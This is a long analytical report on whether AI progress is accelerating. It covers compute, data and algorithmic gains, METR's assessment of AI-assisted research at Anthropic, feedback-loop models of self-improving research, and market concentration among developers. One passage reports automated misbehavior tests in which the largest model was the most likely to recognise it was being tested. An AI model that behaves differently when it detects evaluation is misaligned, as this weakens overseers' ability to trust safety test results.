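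Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, these include models that advanced the frontier. That favors the second history, at least for those models. Kaplan likewise credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Compute would still matter a great deal, because developers also need it for experiments, RL and generating training text.

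We would need to know OpenAI's training compute to judge gw's argument, and we don't. Even if we did, a plot could not show whether the better methods came from people working as before or from AI speeding up the research, or whether the models had improved at everything or mainly at code.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan values loss as a research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to push loss below set limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

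Developers can also change a model's loss without changing how useful the model is. In 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, a developer could alter how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and report a worse loss while the model performed just as well after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. If OpenAI changed how it ended its pretraining runs over the past three years, some of the movement on its chart might reflect that choice and not better models.

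Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with more intensive RL, which might be less safe. In automated tests of four Claude models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehavior and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested.

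Loss and ability diverged again in 2026, in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own capability index. On December 5, Techkoll reports, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. If OpenAI's models improved mainly at using long series of tokens before 2026, and have since improved relatively more at predicting single tokens, benchmark scores could have kept rising at a steady rate throughout.

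METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, the break should be easier to see on tasks that models must answer without written reasoning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has found that its models can do more of these tasks as their loss falls. This fits the hypothesis, but a proper test would need to check whether progress on these tasks also sped up in early 2026, when loss began falling faster.

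## Is progress in what models can do speeding up, and what drives it?

The two best-known measures of AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, have risen roughly twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Reasoning models probably account for most of that change. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and METR thinks they are still improving so fast mainly because AI now helps Anthropic's staff do research. If so, AI could keep offsetting diminishing returns as it improves, whereas a boost from reinforcement learning would be more likely to run out.

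### What a point and an hour mean

No single benchmark can track AI for long. Weak models get almost nothing right on a hard test, and strong models get almost everything right on an easy one. Epoch AI deals with this by combining many overlapping results and estimating two things at once: how able each model is and how difficult each test is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built to be comparable with the ECI:

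P = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI fits the same kind of S-shaped curve to scores on whole benchmarks.

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model scoring 150 is not 15% better than one scoring 130.

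Suppose that on two imaginary tests, every 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by four:

| ECI score | Correct answers on the easier test | Correct answers on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 130 | 50% | 6% |
| 140 | 80% | 20% |
| 150 | 94% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 80% |

Ability rises by the same amount in each row, but someone who watched only the easier test would think progress had almost stopped after 150, while someone who watched only the harder one would think it had just sped up sharply.

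On this index, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points a year, so a formula that stretched the top of the scale would give a different answer. Early scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133, which includes the scores of the following year's best models.

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, but people often misread it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

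This scale measures a task's difficulty by the hours a skilled person new to the project would need. A two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new employee could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need less. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

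GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon mostly reflects how many tasks of a given length a model can do at all, and only partly chance variation between attempts.

### How much faster?

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came around when developers introduced reasoning models.

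In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, the mathematics index and a programming test called WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to the early results on each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. All of the measures except WeirdML V2 showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Overall, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

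Several curves that keep bending upward fit the data almost as well, so we cannot tell from these data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts, because continued acceleration would soon take progress far above the faster but steady climb that a single speedup implies.

METR's latest figures show a larger change than the 40% that Epoch AI found. The original estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about 1.9 times as often as first estimated, which is close to the change in the ECI. METR also had to add harder tasks, because its previous set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours and the best public models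 now reach up to 27 hours.

The estimate could be wrong if METR has misjudged how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

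The trend is more reliable than its individual points because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which is that METR's harder tasks may have attracted more skilled people. If those people worked twice as fast as the people timed on the easier tasks, a 27-hour horizon would equal 54 hours at the slower group's pace, and progress would have been faster than METR reports.

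It is less clear how far the speed-up extends beyond programming and mathematics. Most of the tasks behind the three accelerating measures come from these fields, which suit RL especially well. WeirdML V2, the one measure that showed no speed-up, gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this kind of work. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

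METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show only how good the models are now, so progress on judgment could also be speeding up, from a lower starting point.

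Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break like the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026. Techkoll reports that both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly. According to METR's tentative explanation of December 5, better prediction and better use of long answers therefore raise the same score. But for the total to stay on trend, one kind of gain must have slowed at about the time the other sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI shifted effort from RL to pretraining, but no published figures show that it did.

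### Compute, methods and data

A factor can drive progress without speeding it up. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold every year, it can drive a great deal of progress, but at a steady pace, because each year brings the same fourfold increase. For progress to speed up, the developer needs compute to grow faster than before, methods or data to improve faster, or a new source of gains such as RL.

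For several years, the standard estimate of the gains from better methods came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024). Using results from 2012 to 2023, the paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. This is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, the same rate that Gundlach and colleagues use in their model of weaker developers. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods. Its estimate did not separate better model designs from better training text.

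Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to make that separation. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing loss would not have been fair when the models learned from different text.

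Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better data without a new design. The 2019 training data held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 training data drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

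Multiplying the two gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency would have grown about 500-fold over the same period. The studies used different measures, and leading developers have private methods and data that a test of public ones would miss. Scale may be another reason for the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some of the most important methods save more compute in larger runs, and 10^19 operations is a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10^26.

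Patel and Han themselves are cautious about applying the result to large models. They think the main contribution of research on model design was to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to finish. A design that solves one of these problems may save little compute in a small model that never had the problem.

They also expect carefully chosen text to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out more useful text, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer would then have to repeat dozens of times. Leading developers train on up to 100 times as much text as the 2022 scaling law recommends, so they would run short especially soon.

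If data has been the main source of gains, pretraining progress could stall once developers have made the most of the text they have. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think this is happening, and they did not test model-written text, which the leading developers use widely. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues more optimistically that many past improvements in data came from training a model on each version of the text and comparing the results, and that automated researchers could run a great many such experiments.

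### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI is already speeding up research in this way. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

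In findings published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence that progress is speeding up is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

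Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer reduced the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It also matters whether the scores jumped once or began to climb more steeply. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, introduced a new top family of Anthropic models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at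 Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. The steeper slope could continue, but Anthropic would need another new model family to repeat the jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considers that figure very uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, an 80% share means Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

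Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

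METR's independence was limited in other ways. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also recognises that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

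Still, METR's estimate was close to Anthropic's private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI of less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

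The difference between "less than two" and "about two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the threshold as overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

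### A late boost from RL?

AI assistance may not be needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up if, as nostalgebraist suspects, Anthropic got the same boost from RL that OpenAI had got a year earlier, in 2024. Hardly anyone credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar speed-up should have a different cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. If RL had doubled the pace of progress and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the industry should now be moving at about four times its original pace. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it was still slightly faster afterwards and could overtake OpenAI.

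METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress over a period that began in March 2024, most of which came after OpenAI's speed-up. The best models from all companies had therefore already been improving quickly, so Anthropic's faster pace could raise their rate of improvement only modestly.

OpenAI's recent record gives nostalgebraist some further support. OpenAI also has strong coding models, so if AI assistance were doubling the pace of research, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time. METR saw no such speedup in the ability measures in early 2026. OpenAI's loss did start to fall much faster then, but gw attributes that to a delayed scale-up of pretraining.

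The timing somewhat weakens nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its models' scores began to climb faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which matches the earlier pace of about 15 points a year. nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic greatly increased its RL only after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not publish its RL compute.

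METR and nostalgebraist may largely agree about how the speed-up began, since METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance contributed in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept Anthropic moving quickly since then. METR has seen private evidence on this and nostalgebraist has not, which is a good reason to give METR's view some extra weight, though readers can't check that evidence themselves.

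### When could AI research outrun diminishing returns?

If AI speeds up research, it could start a loop in which better models help build better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: greater ability provides more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort leads to greater ability. Progress can keep accelerating without extra chips only if all three stages are strong enough.

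Evidence on the first stage has changed quickly. METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers take 20% longer on tasks in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). It began a new experiment in August 2025, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the most reluctant, so the results likely understate the benefit. According to Cotra, by late 2026 Anthropic's staff were telling the company that its internal models multiplied their work about 12-fold.

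That figure comes from people's own impressions and would be hard to reach. To work 12 times as fast, researchers could leave no more than a twelfth of their work at human speed, even if AI did the rest instantly. People probably still make many of the decisions about what to study, because the models cannot yet design a useful test of AI. If a fifth of the work stayed at human speed, researchers could work at most five times as fast.

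In the second stage, a shortage of chips may limit what extra labour can achieve, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model to estimate how much extra labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. The model assumes that growth in training compute and improvements in methods each normally provide half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute for experiments also matter equally, research effort grows as the square root of labour, so tripling that effort takes nine times the labour.

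Applying the same assumptions to METR's estimates gives very different amounts of labour:

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Increase in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to a much wider range in research labour, from AI adding less than 50% to Anthropic's labour to multiplying it 23-fold. Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the speed-up and estimates an initial increase of four- to ninefold, then settles on perhaps tenfold today because ideas have since become harder to find. This is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff, but the match is weak support because both numbers are rough and different assumptions would have changed Cotra's estimate considerably.

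Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which the scarcest input limits everything else. Progress sped up even though growth in compute did not. This argument depends on AI labour having caused the speed-up. If better use of RL caused it instead, we have learned much less about what happens when labour grows faster than compute.

A shortage of chips could still hold research back later. Some new methods may work only in larger training runs, and skilled labour could not replace the chips needed to discover and use them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic removed METR's detailed evidence on bottlenecks.

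Diminishing returns enter at the third stage. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain requires more effort. In the past, developers offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Cotra argues that if they now use up ideas twice as fast, research labour also has to grow faster just to maintain the new pace. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution would have to keep rising.

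The three stages can be combined in a simple condition. Suppose that chips are fixed and that better methods have just doubled a developer's efficiency. Call m the factor by which this doubling increases research labour, and h the factor by which it makes the next doubling harder. With labour and chips equally important, research effort grows by √m, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × h / √m

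Progress speeds up if √m is greater than h and slows down if it is smaller. The following table uses an invented h of 1.6 and a first doubling that takes four months. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies labour by four in the strong loop and by two in the weak loop. The last column starts like the strong loop, but from the fifth doubling onward researchers have too few chips to use any more labour.

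| Doubling of efficiency | Strong loop | Weak loop | Strong loop, then too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 months | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| Second | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Sixth | 1.3 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

AI increases research labour in all three cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the strong loop. The first and last columns are identical for the first four doublings, so a year of rapid acceleration would not prove that it will continue. Even in the strong loop, some limit would have to stop the acceleration within 20 months, because otherwise an infinite number of doublings would fit into that time.

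None of this changes the scaling law. With the 2022 exponent, halving the reducible loss still takes about 90 times as much effective compute, or six and a half doublings. If better methods alone supplied those doublings, they would take about 15 months in the strong loop and more than three years in the weak one. A developer that also bought more chips would reach that point sooner in both cases.

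Davidson now considers the first stage much stronger than before, the second somewhat stronger and the third slightly stronger. Part of the case for the third is that RL produced more progress than the growth in research effort suggested. Davidson argues that people who doubt AI labour caused the recent speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage even more, because something still made progress faster. That inference is weaker if RL was a one-time opportunity, since finding one easy improvement does not make the next one easier to find.

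Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces another, leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence doesn't yet settle whether progress will feed on itself enough to keep accelerating. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

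## Do rising costs drive weaker developers out?

Rising costs have helped push several companies out of the race to build the best models, but others have kept joining, and no developer is close to a monopoly. The best evidence that costs may still exclude weaker developers is that most revenue goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though users have spread across many more companies.

### Why higher costs could leave fewer developers

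Each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a developer that wants to keep up with the leaders has to keep multiplying its spending. Better methods don't change this, since its rivals have them too.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use the model. Serving each customer then costs relatively little. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year. A developer with 100 million customers spends $30 per customer, while one with 10 million spends $120. The larger developer can charge $40 and make a profit, but at that price the smaller one loses $80 on every customer. One model can also write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so the larger developer can spread its training cost over many industries.

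Buyers may widen the gap by preferring the best model. Willison quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A developer that consistently releases comparable models a few months late earns less and has less to spend on its next model.

Korinek and Vipra conclude that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast". But the AI market is growing, and they say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. In the following example, two developers each have $2 billion in revenue and a $1 billion training cost that grows 2.4-fold a year. One developer's revenue grows 1.5-fold a year and the other's threefold.

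| Year | Training cost | Slower developer's revenue | Share spent on training | Faster developer's revenue | Share spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 50% | $2 billion | 50% |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion | 80% | $6 billion | 40% |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $4.5 billion | 128% | $18 billion | 32% |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 205% | $54 billion | 26% |

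The slower developer more than triples its revenue in three years, which would be excellent in most industries, but after the first year it can't pay for a leading model unless investors cover the difference.

The growth rate of 2.4-fold comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which estimated the hardware and energy costs of final training runs since 2016. More recent estimates fall on either side of that figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost in the example would reach $43 billion after three years and take up 79% of even the faster developer's revenue. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the most expensive run cost only about ten times as much in July 2026 as GPT-4 did in 2023, so costs roughly doubled each year. At that slower rate, the slower developer would fall short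 in the third year instead of the second.

The final training run is also only part of a developer's costs. Epoch AI estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Developers need compute for experiments and for serving customers too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the three months from July to September 2026.

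Serving customers has become expensive enough to weaken the argument from fixed costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than the price of compute is falling, and that the industry cannot buy enough compute to meet demand. If serving each customer in the first example cost $200 instead of $20, the larger developer's total cost per customer would be $210 and the smaller developer's would be $300. The smaller developer's costs would then be about 1.4 times its rival's instead of four times.

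### When a bigger market has no more room

A growing market usually has room for more companies. If a factory costs $1 billion and the industry earns $5 billion to cover the cost of factories, five can survive, and if the industry doubles in size, ten can. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist Sutton developed a theory of industries where growth doesn't make room for more companies.

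A sunk cost is money that a company cannot recover if it leaves the industry. In some industries, technology largely determines this cost. In others, companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive than their rivals'. As the market grows in the second kind of industry, winning customers becomes more valuable, so companies spend more to win them. The extra revenue goes into these larger budgets instead of supporting more competitors.

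The economic historian Bakker (2003), in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, gives Sutton's measure of how strongly an industry tends toward this outcome:

α = (π / Y) / K

Here Y is the industry's total sales before one company outspends the others. K is that company's new budget as a multiple of the average budget, and π is what the company then earns before subtracting its new budget.

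The measure implies a limit on the number of companies. If N companies share the industry's sales, Y, and none spends more than it earns, the average budget is at most Y/N. Outspending the others then costs at most KY/N and brings in αKY, so it is profitable whenever N is greater than 1/α. With an α of 0.2, one company can profit by outspending the rest in any industry with more than five companies. Y cancels out, so the limit does not depend on the size of the market.

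The value of α depends on how many customers a bigger budget can win. It is low for flow meters, which Sutton studied, because different types suit different buyers, and a company that improves one type wins few buyers of the others. A general-purpose AI model can win customers in many fields at once, which suggests a higher α. But if returns diminish so sharply that buyers hardly notice the improvement from ten times the spending, α is low and many developers can survive. Diminishing returns therefore drive out weaker developers only if customers care a great deal about small improvements.

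Bakker uses the theory to explain how Hollywood came to dominate film. In the 1900s, European companies supplied as much as 60% of the American market. Then some American companies began making long feature films with famous actors and expensive sets. Fox's yearly production budget rose from $92,000 in 1914 to about $4 million in 1917, in constant dollars. By the end of the First World War, the Europeans' share of the American market had fallen to about 5%, and eight companies went on to dominate the international industry.

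The European companies were profitable overall and released about as much film in America in 1919 as in 1914, but the market had grown much larger. Bakker had incomplete data and accepts that the war probably held the Europeans back too. Still, the case shows how a company could grow and make money yet become unimportant because its rivals were spending so much more. AI developers have one advantage that the European film companies lacked. They can adopt many of their rivals' methods, whereas copyright prevented anyone from copying a hit film.

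### Who left the race, and why

Several developers have stopped competing to build the best general models or have become part of larger companies:

| Year | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Inflection AI | Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff and paid $650 million for a license |
| 2024 | Adept | Amazon made a similar deal |
| 2024 | Character.ai | Google made a similar deal |
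| 2025 | 01.AI | It stopped training the largest models |
| 2025 | Baichuan | It turned to medical AI |
| 2026 | xAI | It became part of SpaceX but still trains models |

Korinek and Vipra think that the rising cost of leading models played an important role in the three deals of 2024. Adept's explanation supports this, because the company said that continuing to build its own general models would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money. Character.ai gave a somewhat different reason, that other companies now offered many good pretrained models. Even a developer that can afford to train a model may decide not to if it can use someone else's for less. The buyers also wanted the start-ups' researchers, so similar deals might have happened even if compute had been cheap.

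In China, 01.AI and Baichuan were among six prominent start-ups. Osawa, in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, contrasts the group's difficulties with DeepSeek's technical success, and adds that the Chinese industry as a whole had not worked out how to make money. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that only large companies could afford to train the biggest models. But 01.AI then began selling products built on DeepSeek's open-weight models, so competition from a free model, as well as cost, probably contributed to its difficulties. Two others in the group, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still train strong models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks a Z.ai model as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks.

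xAI fits the argument least well. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, and presented their merger as a way to build data centers in space. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI then agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, and part of Colossus 2, to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A developer that couldn't afford enough compute would be unlikely to rent so much to a rival. More likely, Anthropic had customers who could use the chips more profitably. xAI also does not seem to be giving up, since it is expanding Colossus 2.

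Meta's experience is further evidence that compute is not enough. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, although Meta used much of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

### New competitors and falling prices

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (September 2023), Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models, with intense competition among developers behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 developers with models that people rated above the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which they took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

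OpenAI still had the top-rated model in November 2024, but users preferred its answers to those of Google's best model only about 55% of the time. A lead that small gives most buyers little reason to pay more. Passing the original GPT-4 was also easier than matching the better models released since, so most of the 16 developers belonged to the second group Vipra and Korinek had described.

Later figures show that the market has continued to become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. The index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to about 2,090 three years later, equivalent to a change from about two equal companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from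 nothing to 13% in 18 months. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) likewise finds that more developers are performing near the top and that usage is spreading among them.

Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, partly because of competition and partly because models became cheaper to run. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that the leading models are largely alike and customers can switch easily, so it is hard for any developer to keep its prices high.

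However, low prices could eventually leave fewer competitors, because developers that charge little more than the cost of serving customers can't recover the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of internet platforms, when many companies lost money for years in the hope of becoming dominant. Most failed, and the few survivors earned large profits.

### Many users, little revenue

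Revenue is much more concentrated than usage. OpenAI and Anthropic receive 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to a headline in The Information, but that figure excludes large companies such as Google. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Yet Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to the fund manager Evli, which cites Bloomberg. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most, so Chinese developers' share may be lower elsewhere.

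Price explains much of the difference between usage and revenue. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. If one developer charges a fiftieth of another's price and each handles half the usage, the cheaper one receives about 2% of the revenue. People can also run an open-weight model on their own hardware and pay its developer nothing.

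Weaker developers may therefore stop competing at the frontier but stay in business. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which the largest training runs cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while a "good enough" model built on someone else's open-weight model costs about $5 million. The most advanced models would become luxury products for the minority of customers who need them. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese developers, who have less capital and fewer advanced chips, are already following a similar strategy by concentrating on cheap, open models and practical uses. This strategy could work well as long as someone keeps releasing strong open-weight models to build on.

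Among leading developers, a smaller budget has not always meant falling behind. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented compute in both 2024 and 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Evli. Anthropic was not poor, since Amazon and Google had both invested in it, but OpenAI started with more compute, users and revenue.

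Korinek and Vipra argue that a lead could become harder to overcome if better models speed up research, because the leader might pull further ahead with each new model. They saw only early signs of this in 2024. If METR is right that AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's faster progress, the record of successful newcomers may be a poor guide to the next few years.

### Can even the leaders keep paying?

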